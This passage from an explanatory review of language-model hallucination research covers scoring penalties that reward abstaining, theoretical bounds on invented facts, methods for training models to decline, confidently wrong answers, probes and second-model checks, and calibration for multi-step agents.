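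points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − *t*.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first abstains and the second guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. Under ordinary scoring, the first model scores 60 and the second averages 70. At *t* = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the second model averages 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the first still scores 60.

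Penalties of this kind are old, and several national exams have used them, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the question, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. They want developers of the main tests to adopt this practice, since a separate test of hallucination (plausible but false output) does little to offset dozens of leaderboards that reward guessing.

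In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) to see whether a scoring rule would favour a simple technique for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The technique lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. When the questions stated the scoring rule, it raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model never abstained and instead chose the better of its two answers.

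In the same experiment, stating the stakes made the models more cautious, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still far from following the stated rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than a tenth of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

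Scoring may not be the main obstacle. A developer can choose to accept lower accuracy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. The experiment shows which scoring rule would favor a technique that reduces errors, but not whether developers would then adopt it. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues concede other limits. Their three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, and they exclude hedged answers and clarifying questions. How much an error matters depends on the user, so any threshold written into a test is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that openly stating an arbitrary threshold is still better than keeping the hidden threshold of zero in today's tests.

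### Why the first stage of training produces inventions

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that does this well has to invent some facts, even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training text give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday sentences from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A good predictor has to reserve about 20% of its probability for such sentences, so about 20% of the birthday sentences it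 generates will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to work out those birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

In general, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts that appear once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when the training set is large and possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. Here, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability also make up about that share of real text. A model can meet this condition without stating how confident it is in its answers.

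The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. There is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about capital cities, which appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about the titles of published articles, which usually appear in several places. Models were notorious for inventing references when the paper came out, so something else must explain that failure, such as a limit on how much a model can store.

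Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to prompts and to training text that contains "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a test set in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ,

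where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones and δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test set and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of what the model generates will be wrong. Generating valid text is thus at least as hard as recognising it, and the familiar causes of bad classification (too little data, a model too weak for the pattern) also cause inventions.

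The theorems make strong assumptions. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the original framework has no prompts and no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement not in Wikipedia. The 2025 extension adds prompts and defines errors separately, but it still assumes that all training text is valid.

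Neither theorem implies that a finished chatbot must invent things. A program with a database of questions and a calculator could answer the questions these cover, write "I don't know" otherwise, and never hallucinate. The theorem implies only that such a program can't be calibrated in the sense above. Developers give up some of that calibration in post-training, the later stages of training, where they can teach a model to abstain.

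### Teaching a model to decline

The first widely cited methods used ordinary fine-tuning. In R-Tuning (2024), the developer tests the model on training questions, labels those beyond its knowledge as cases for abstaining, and trains it on the labeled questions. This testing takes a lot of compute, and the labels apply only to the version of the model tested.

Later methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. One method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 moves this threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25%.

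In practice, changing the reward for abstaining hardly changed how often models abstained. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters with all three versions of TruthRL and tested them on three sets of factual questions. With rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the models answered 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4% of the questions on average. A developer who wants a more cautious model therefore can't rely on raising this reward.

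The problem probably comes from the training algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces it to vanishing learning signals. The algorithm compares a model's attempts at the same question with each other. Once every attempt is a refusal, they all earn the same reward, whatever its size, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

A confidence threshold outside the model avoids this problem because the developer can change it at any time. To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Without this step, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first would make fewer errors and the second would give more right answers, but we couldn't tell from these figures which is better at choosing when to abstain.

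At equal coverage, a trained model can make fewer errors because it answers better or because it is better at declining questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it declines 30 questions, 25 of which it used to get wrong, and makes 4 fewer errors than before on the other 70. It now makes 40 − 25 − 4 = 11 errors in 70 answers, or 15.7%. A threshold on the old model that declined equally well would leave 15 errors in 70 answers, or 21.4%, so the difference comes entirely from better answers. The 5 questions that the old model got right and the new one declines are needless refusals.

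The table gives average results for three training methods. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training goes on. The last column shows the researchers' own method, which first trains the model only for accuracy and then applies a threshold to a probe's output.

| Training method | Questions answered | Error rate after this training | Original model with a semantic-entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
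|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a semantic-entropy threshold to the original model, which requires no training. TruthRL did better than the threshold, but only because it improved the answers. On average, the original model had given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the threshold declined. About one in six refusals by either method was therefore needless, in the sense that the original model had answered correctly.

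The researchers' own method beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points across all three reward settings. That lead came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering and scored 5 points higher with their method. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. All the tests used short factual questions, which the models answered from memory, and another language model graded the answers.

The result still complicates the argument about incentives. The accuracy training gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so an abstention scored the same as an error, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. Yet the whole system made slightly fewer errors than those with a separate reward for abstaining, because a probe decided afterwards whether to abstain. Without the probe, a developer would be shipping a model trained to guess.

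Accuracy training can also weaken the signals used with a threshold. In the Llama model, it often substantially lowered the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe was less affected because the researchers retrained it on the newly trained model's activations, which requires answers already marked right or wrong.

### Rewarding confidence instead of refusal

A developer can also train the stated confidence itself and leave the decision to a threshold. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) has the model write a confidence *s* next to its answer and gives it

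1[correct] − (*s* − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term, known as the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. One that states 60% expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, object that a threshold needs discrimination rather than calibration. Their reward depends on rank. The system pools all the attempts in a training batch and orders them by stated confidence, from the lowest (rank 1) to the highest (rank *N*). An attempt with rank *r* gains or loses

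1/*N* + 1/(*N* − 1) + … + 1/(*N* − *r* + 1),

depending on whether it is right or wrong. In a batch of four, the amounts are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the most confident error costs about eight times as much as the least confident one. The formula comes from the area under the risk-coverage curve, in which a confident error counts at almost every threshold and a doubtful one only when the system answers nearly everything. The actual batches held 1,536 attempts, 32 at each of 48 questions.

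Luo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with each kind of reward. The overall accuracy of the versions was similar, but their confidence was very different. To compare like with like, the researchers looked only at questions that all the trained versions got right or all got wrong:

| Reward for | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
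|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Confidence ranking | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The calibration reward produced confidence levels that matched the model's overall accuracy but hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The model mostly learned to lower its confidence on both. In principle the reward also favours separation, because a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets more reward for reporting higher confidence in the right ones. The ranking reward produced worse calibration but better selection. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right, compared with 53.5% after calibration training, 45.5% after accuracy training and 46.0% before any training.

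On six other sets of questions, the ranking-trained model still had the best risk-coverage curve. The versions trained for accuracy or calibration had slightly worse curves than the original model. Training a model's confidence on one kind of question can therefore make that confidence less useful on others.

A test on medical exam questions shows how little such a model may answer when errors are serious. The trained versions got 57% to 59% right, and the researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which accuracy would reach 75%. They found none for the accuracy-trained version. With a threshold, the calibration-trained version answered 1.4% of the test questions and got 72.2% of those right, below the target. The ranking-trained version answered 3.0% and got 78.9% of those right.

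These percentages are based on very few answers. The ranking-trained version answered about 38 of 1,273 questions and got 8 wrong. Under the exact bound described earlier, its true error rate could be as high as about 35%, so the test doesn't establish that the model meets the target. A person would also have to handle the other 97% of the questions. Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model to answer more.

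### Why a model answers anyway

Instructions in a prompt often fail to make a model abstain. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier large-scale tests in which even leading models didn't reliably abstain from questions that nobody could answer because they concerned an unknown future, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Using a larger model or longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve this.

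Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause inside smaller models. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible first token. The researchers calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracting it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

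The study measured the margin in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions. Each set mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The margin was usually lower for the unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81 for separating the two kinds. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

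The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached a dial to each one that could turn its output down to nothing. They first set the dials to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the dials toward open and, separately, toward closed. Dials on irrelevant components moved with the push, while those on important components resisted it.

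Between 2% and 12% of the components mattered, depending on the model. In a recurring pattern, components in the earlier layers pushed the margin towards answering, and components in later layers pushed it back towards abstaining, but often not far enough to make the model abstain. For example, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen ended with a margin of +3.25 in favour of answering a question that has no known answer, even though later components pushed towards abstaining.

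Amplifying the late components a thousandfold barely changed how many unanswerable questions the models answered. But amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, so the two groups do not have equal and opposite effects.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control, in which the model has the information that a question is unanswerable but doesn't use it. The AUROC alone supports a weaker claim, because a signal that is right on most questions may be missing on the ones where the model goes wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a small classifier they trained on the activations of the important components. Its decisions about whether to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin's, and it made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. The components' separate contributions therefore contain information that the model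 loses when it adds them up.

The classifier also improved decisions on sets of questions it had not seen and in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. But its training labels mark whether a question has an answer, and a model can get an answerable question wrong. If a student asks what year a treaty was signed, for example, the question has an answer, so these labels don't train the classifier to stop a model that has learned the wrong year.

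## Do uncertainty signals miss the confidently wrong answers?

A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty will usually give the same wrong year every time someone asks, and a confidence threshold lets the error through. Other wrong answers change from one attempt to the next, and the signals described so far can detect them. How consistent an error is varies by degree, but it largely determines what abstention can achieve. Phillips and colleagues call the spread of sampled answers only a proxy for the risk of error, and a confident error produces little or no spread.

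### The floor under selective risk

Raising a confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first and the most confident last. If less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones, loosening the threshold can't lower the average error rate. The error rate among the most confident answers is then the lowest selective risk that any threshold on the score can reach. This fails only where the score ranks answers backwards, as confidence did for one group in the CelebA photographs.

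*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) lets us calculate this floor for questions about company accounts. Each question in the FinQA set comes with an extract from a real filing, and the model has to find one to three figures in it and work out a change, a ratio or a share. Three open models each answered every question once, as they would for a user, and then eight more times with some randomness. Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, along with the error rates calculated from them.

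| Model | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Wavering and right | Wavering and wrong | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 30% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 15% |

If Qwen3-8B answers only when it is unanimous (eight matches out of eight), its error rate falls from 30% to 23%. About two thirds of the questions it declines would have received a wrong answer, but 19 of every 100 questions still get one. The threshold can't go any higher, so a developer who needs an error rate of 10% can't reach it with this signal. In this situation, Dong and Shinnou's method reports that the target is unattainable.

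Llama is the least accurate of the three models, but it has the lowest floor because it often changes its answer, which exposes most of its errors. If a system sent every question on which the model changed its answer to a person who never made mistakes, 19 errors per 100 questions would remain with Qwen and about 5 with Llama. The person would have to answer 17 of every 100 questions with Qwen and 65 with Llama.

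Eight repeats can't distinguish a model that always gives a certain wrong answer from one that nearly always does. If the model gives it 95% of the time, the probability that all eight repeats match is 0.95^8, or 66%. With 50 repeats, the probability is 8%. Sampling 50 times would therefore lower the floor somewhat, but it would take about six times as much compute and still miss the errors that the model repeats every time.

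The floor also depends on the task. On TAT-QA, a set of shorter and simpler questions about company reports, only 4% to 7% of all answers were unanimous and wrong. Grading errors may also account for part of the figure, since Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the automatic grades are wrong, split about equally between correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct.

### How common are confident errors?

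The answer depends on what counts as confident. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) used the confidence that a model states. GPT-4.1-mini had to choose an answer to each of 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subject areas, and it got 36% of them wrong. On 21% of all the questions, it was wrong and stated a confidence of at least 80%, so more than half of its errors were confident.

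When the prompt allowed the model to abstain, confident errors fell to 2.8% of the questions. But the model answered only 43% of the questions and gave half as many right answers as before, and a quarter of its answers were still wrong. When the prompt also told the model to criticise its own answer, the results fell in between, with 57% of questions answered and 6.4% confidently wrong. Okutomi compiled the questions and their answer key without independent reviewers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

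In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for another kind of confident error, on facts that the model can get right. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from trivia and Google searches, repeating each question six times, and kept those that a model got right every time. Then they asked again with different instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

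Between 3% and 14% of these reliable answers turned wrong under the new instructions, depending on the model, the questions and the style of instruction. Of the new errors, 9% to 43% came with high certainty, measured by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the runner-up, or semantic entropy. Together, these ranges imply that high-certainty errors affected at most a few percent of the facts that a model had reliably got right. The study leaves out false beliefs, because a model that has learned the wrong year, for example, never gets the question right.

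Training a model to follow instructions, as developers do for chatbots, seems to make the problem worse. In the basic version of Mistral, about 20% of these errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while in the instruction-trained version about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more. A larger model did not help with Gemma, whose errors had about the same certainty at 27 billion parameters as at 9 billion.

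Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted errors by whether asking the question differently could produce the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model got one wrong, the researchers asked it again with different wording, instructions and levels of randomness. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If no version produced the right answer and the model never expressed doubt, the researchers called the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues had used "confabulation" for something nearly opposite, wrong answers that change for no good reason.

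Of all the errors, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of doubt. When the prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of doubt rose to 32%. This drop may overstate the improvement, because a single expression of doubt in any of a question's many versions took it out of the confabulation group, even if the model answered all the other versions wrongly.

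| Source | What counts as a confident error | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Wrong, and all eight repeats match | 5–19% of all answers |
| Okutomi | Wrong, with a stated confidence of at least 80% | 21% of all answers |
| Simhi and colleagues | Wrong with high certainty, on a question the model had got right six times out of six | 9–43% of errors on such questions |
| Kim, Gal and colleagues | Wrong in every version of the question, with no expression of doubt | 36% of errors, or 4% if some versions invite "I don't know" |

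The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. They also come from models with at most 27 billion parameters and from GPT-4.1-mini, so they are a poor guide to the rates in the strongest current systems. The trend matters more than these rates. Kim, Gal and colleagues point out that as models learn to express doubt more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from signals in the output. In their tests, seven detectors that use uncertainty missed an average of 34% of the confabulations. When the instructions invited doubt, few confabulations remained, and the detectors missed an average of 50% of those. The detectors varied widely, so neither average describes any one of them well.

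### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If confident errors get through because the score is poor, a developer might train a better one. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns from such training. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered directly without writing out their reasoning. A model has either learned the answer to such a question or it hasn't, so faulty reasoning can't confuse the result.

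The probabilities that a model gives to the options yield two numbers for each question. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is wrong. A confidence score that tracks consistency is therefore equally high for a firm false belief and for firm knowledge.

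The researchers added a probe to the end of each model and trained it, together with small adjustments to the model, to predict accuracy from the question alone. The trained copy can no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run it beside the original. They trained on some topics and tested on others, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of that gain may come from the change of format, because the first figure is based on numbers the models wrote and the second on the probe's output.

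The average does not show the failure on confident errors. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the trained confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On many questions where the model nearly always picked the same wrong option, the predicted accuracy was high when it should have been close to zero. The prediction also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although the model's actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

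On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each test was from the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training questions had included easy addition and subtraction as well as harder multiplication. The medical test used specialties that the training had left out.

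They checked this explanation by testing every trained model on all the sets of questions. The predicted confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency everywhere. They also measured how similar the text of each of 38,581 test questions was to the 100 nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer the predicted confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). Similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

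Consistency tracking appeared early in training, before accuracy tracking. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared. Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a first-person signal of how concentrated the model's own beliefs are, available for any question, and accuracy tracking as third-person knowledge, the kind an outside observer could gain by watching how the model does on similar questions. Only third-person knowledge can expose a confident error, and it doesn't extend far beyond the graded examples.

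Their explanation for this limit is that a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth. Its training text contains mistakes, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. When it does, nothing inside the model distinguishes the two. This argument is not a proof, and the arithmetic result shows that enough nearby examples can overcome the limit. Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar questions, because the more accurate a model is, the more often its consistent answers are right.

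All ten models were small and had been compressed to save memory, and every question was multiple choice. The result might be different for larger models, free-text answers or models that reason before answering, but it explains a pattern that also appears in research on probes.

### Probes on confident answers

A probe can get below the floor set by repeated sampling because it can rank answers within the unanimous group. Wang trained one for each model on its graded answers, using the average activations two thirds of the way through the network. Among unanimous FinQA answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best low-compute output signals, token probabilities and P(True), reached 0.55 to 0.62. In a pilot test, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached about 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text, so the probes should be compared with 0.63 rather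 than 0.5.

The probe helps but leaves many errors. If the developer withholds the 30% of Qwen's unanimous answers that the probe rates most doubtful, about 45% of the withheld answers are wrong, and they make up about 60% of the confident errors. The error rate on the remaining answers falls from 23% to about 13%, but the system answers 58% of all questions instead of 83%.

The probe also helps a reviewer who has time to check only 20% of Qwen's answers. If she checks those the probe ranks as most likely to be wrong, she finds 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident ones, compared with 37% and 23% if she uses P(True). The probe had its largest advantage where the model had read the right figures but calculated wrongly, or had given the right number with the wrong sign. On those two types of error, the signals from the output were close to random.

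However, the probes had to be trained on the kind of question they would later judge. When Wang trained them on FinQA and tested them on TAT-QA, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probes usually did worse than the simpler signals. A version that read the activations before the model started its answer did nearly as well as the original probes on unanimous FinQA answers, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.73. Much of what the probes learn therefore seems to be which questions the model tends to get wrong, which resembles the local, third-person knowledge in Yax and colleagues' experiments.

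Probes adapt better to a change of prompt. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors produced by one style of instruction and tested them on errors from another, and the probes came within 5 points of one trained on the second style. The questions came from the same collections, though, so this is a milder test than Wang's. They also compared remedies, but only on errors the model made with certainty about facts it had got right before. Prompting the model to reflect worked worst, abstaining at low certainty worked somewhat better, and probes worked best. Training a probe on more examples of these errors put it 1 to 5 points ahead of the other methods.

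A probe is partly the model's own uncertainty signal and partly an outside check. It uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct, but it learns to do this from thousands of answers that people or programs have graded.

### Asking in other words

Like repeated sampling, rewording a question uses variation in the model's answers as the signal of uncertainty, but it can change an answer that stays the same under repeated sampling. In the study by Kim, Gal and colleagues, at least one version of the question produced the right answer for 62% of errors. About ten rewordings were enough to sort most errors into their final categories.

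It is harder to tell which of the answers is right. For the typical question in that group, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so picking the most common answer would often give a wrong one. The study also doesn't establish how often rewording changes answers that were right to begin with, which would be false alarms for anyone who treats a change as a warning. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, 3% to 14% of reliable answers turned wrong, which suggests that false alarms would not be rare.

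Those experiments also compared the most certain errors that different groups of everyday prompts produced. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the sets of errors from two groups overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for errors picked at random. Certain errors recur across prompts more than other errors do, but a new prompt would still change most of them or make the model less certain of them.

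Okutomi used another method to test whether confident errors are more fragile than confident right answers, adding a little random noise to the numerical form of each question and measuring how far a model's internal state moved. In three open models, the state moved about as far on 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini had got confidently wrong as on 40 that it had got confidently right. Okutomi takes this as a sign that some models settle steadily on a wrong answer. This is weak evidence, because the errors were GPT-4.1-mini's, and the three models tested may not have made them.

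### Retrieval and tools

An outside check compares the answer with something the model did not produce, such as documents found through a search (retrieval). In the tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, while the other types corrected almost none. Even 20% is low for methods that should provide the missing fact, and the researchers suggest that the added text often didn't contain it.

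Professional tools have had similar problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Magesh and colleagues on Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Both products were wrong 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search legal sources before answering.

A model can still be confidently wrong when it has the right document. Wang's FinQA tests gave the models the relevant extract, as perfect retrieval would, and Qwen still got 19% of the questions confidently wrong. In 27% to 38% of the confident errors, depending on the model, the reasoning left out at least one figure that the calculation needed. In another 38% to 53%, the reasoning included all the right figures but the result was wrong.

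A calculator could fix some of the errors in that last group. It would correct an arithmetic slip but return a precise result for the wrong formula, and Wang's sorting does not separate these two kinds of error. A database could likewise check references. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms that models cited in free-text answers were correct, while the others were either the wrong norm or did not exist. A program that looked up each citation would catch the invented ones but pass a real article that doesn't apply to the case. These checks work however confident the answer is, provided that a program can look up or recalculate the part that is wrong.

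### A second model

A second model is the easiest outside check to set up, since it can attempt almost any question. The system answers if the two models agree and abstains or defers if they don't. The check catches a confident error only if the second model doesn't make the same error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used stored answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, and from 349 open models to 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. On the four-option questions, the two models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For the 349 open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

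Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The strong models a developer would most like to use as a check are therefore the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Part of this agreement may have a harmless explanation. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so two good models that agree on the right answer can be counted as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors.

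How often two models are wrong on the same questions matters as much as how often their wrong answers match. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions. They agree on about 65% of questions, and only 2% of the shared answers are wrong. If instead the same questions are hard for both, so that both are wrong on 12%, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they agree on 79% of questions, and 9% of the shared answers are wrong. Keeping only shared answers would still halve the 20% error rate of a single model, but with independent errors it would cut the rate to a tenth.

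Using the second model as a judge has the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues replaced the answer key with one model's answers and graded other models against it. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had given the same one. The overstatement tended to be largest for models from the judge's own company.

Different models shared few of the errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked. On questions that two models both knew how to answer, their sets of errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means the sets are identical. A second model should therefore be more useful against lapses on familiar facts than against falsehoods or faulty methods that both models have learned. A developer can check this by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer on a few hundred graded questions.

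## Can an AI agent tell whether it will succeed?

A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants to know whether the finished repair will work. The agent may read twenty files, edit four, run the tests and edit again. It can report its confidence in each action, but the developer needs the probability that the whole run will succeed. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success at a given point go on to succeed. Lin and colleagues require calibration separately at each point in the run, because underconfidence early on could otherwise cancel out overconfidence later.

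### Why step confidences do not add up

Multiplying an agent's confidences in the steps of a task gives the right probability for the whole task only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task has two steps. Each succeeds half of the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% for each, so the product is 25%. But suppose the same coin decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half of the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the task never succeeds. The product is wrong in both cases, even though the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

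An agent can face a similar coin flip in a real task, such as guessing whether the dates in a file put the day or the month first. If two steps depend on the same guess, they succeed or fail together. If one step works only with the day first and the other only with the month first, they can't both succeed.

For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

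where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. With more than two steps, even the correlations between all the pairs don't settle the answer. The exact method is to multiply the probability that each step succeeds given that every earlier step has succeeded. An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, on that definition, gets through 50 steps 61% of the time.

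Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between an agent's steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a built-in planner. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without a wrong step 62% of the time. Over 50 steps the figures were 14% and 27%. The steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their success rates underestimated the chance of a run with no wrong steps.

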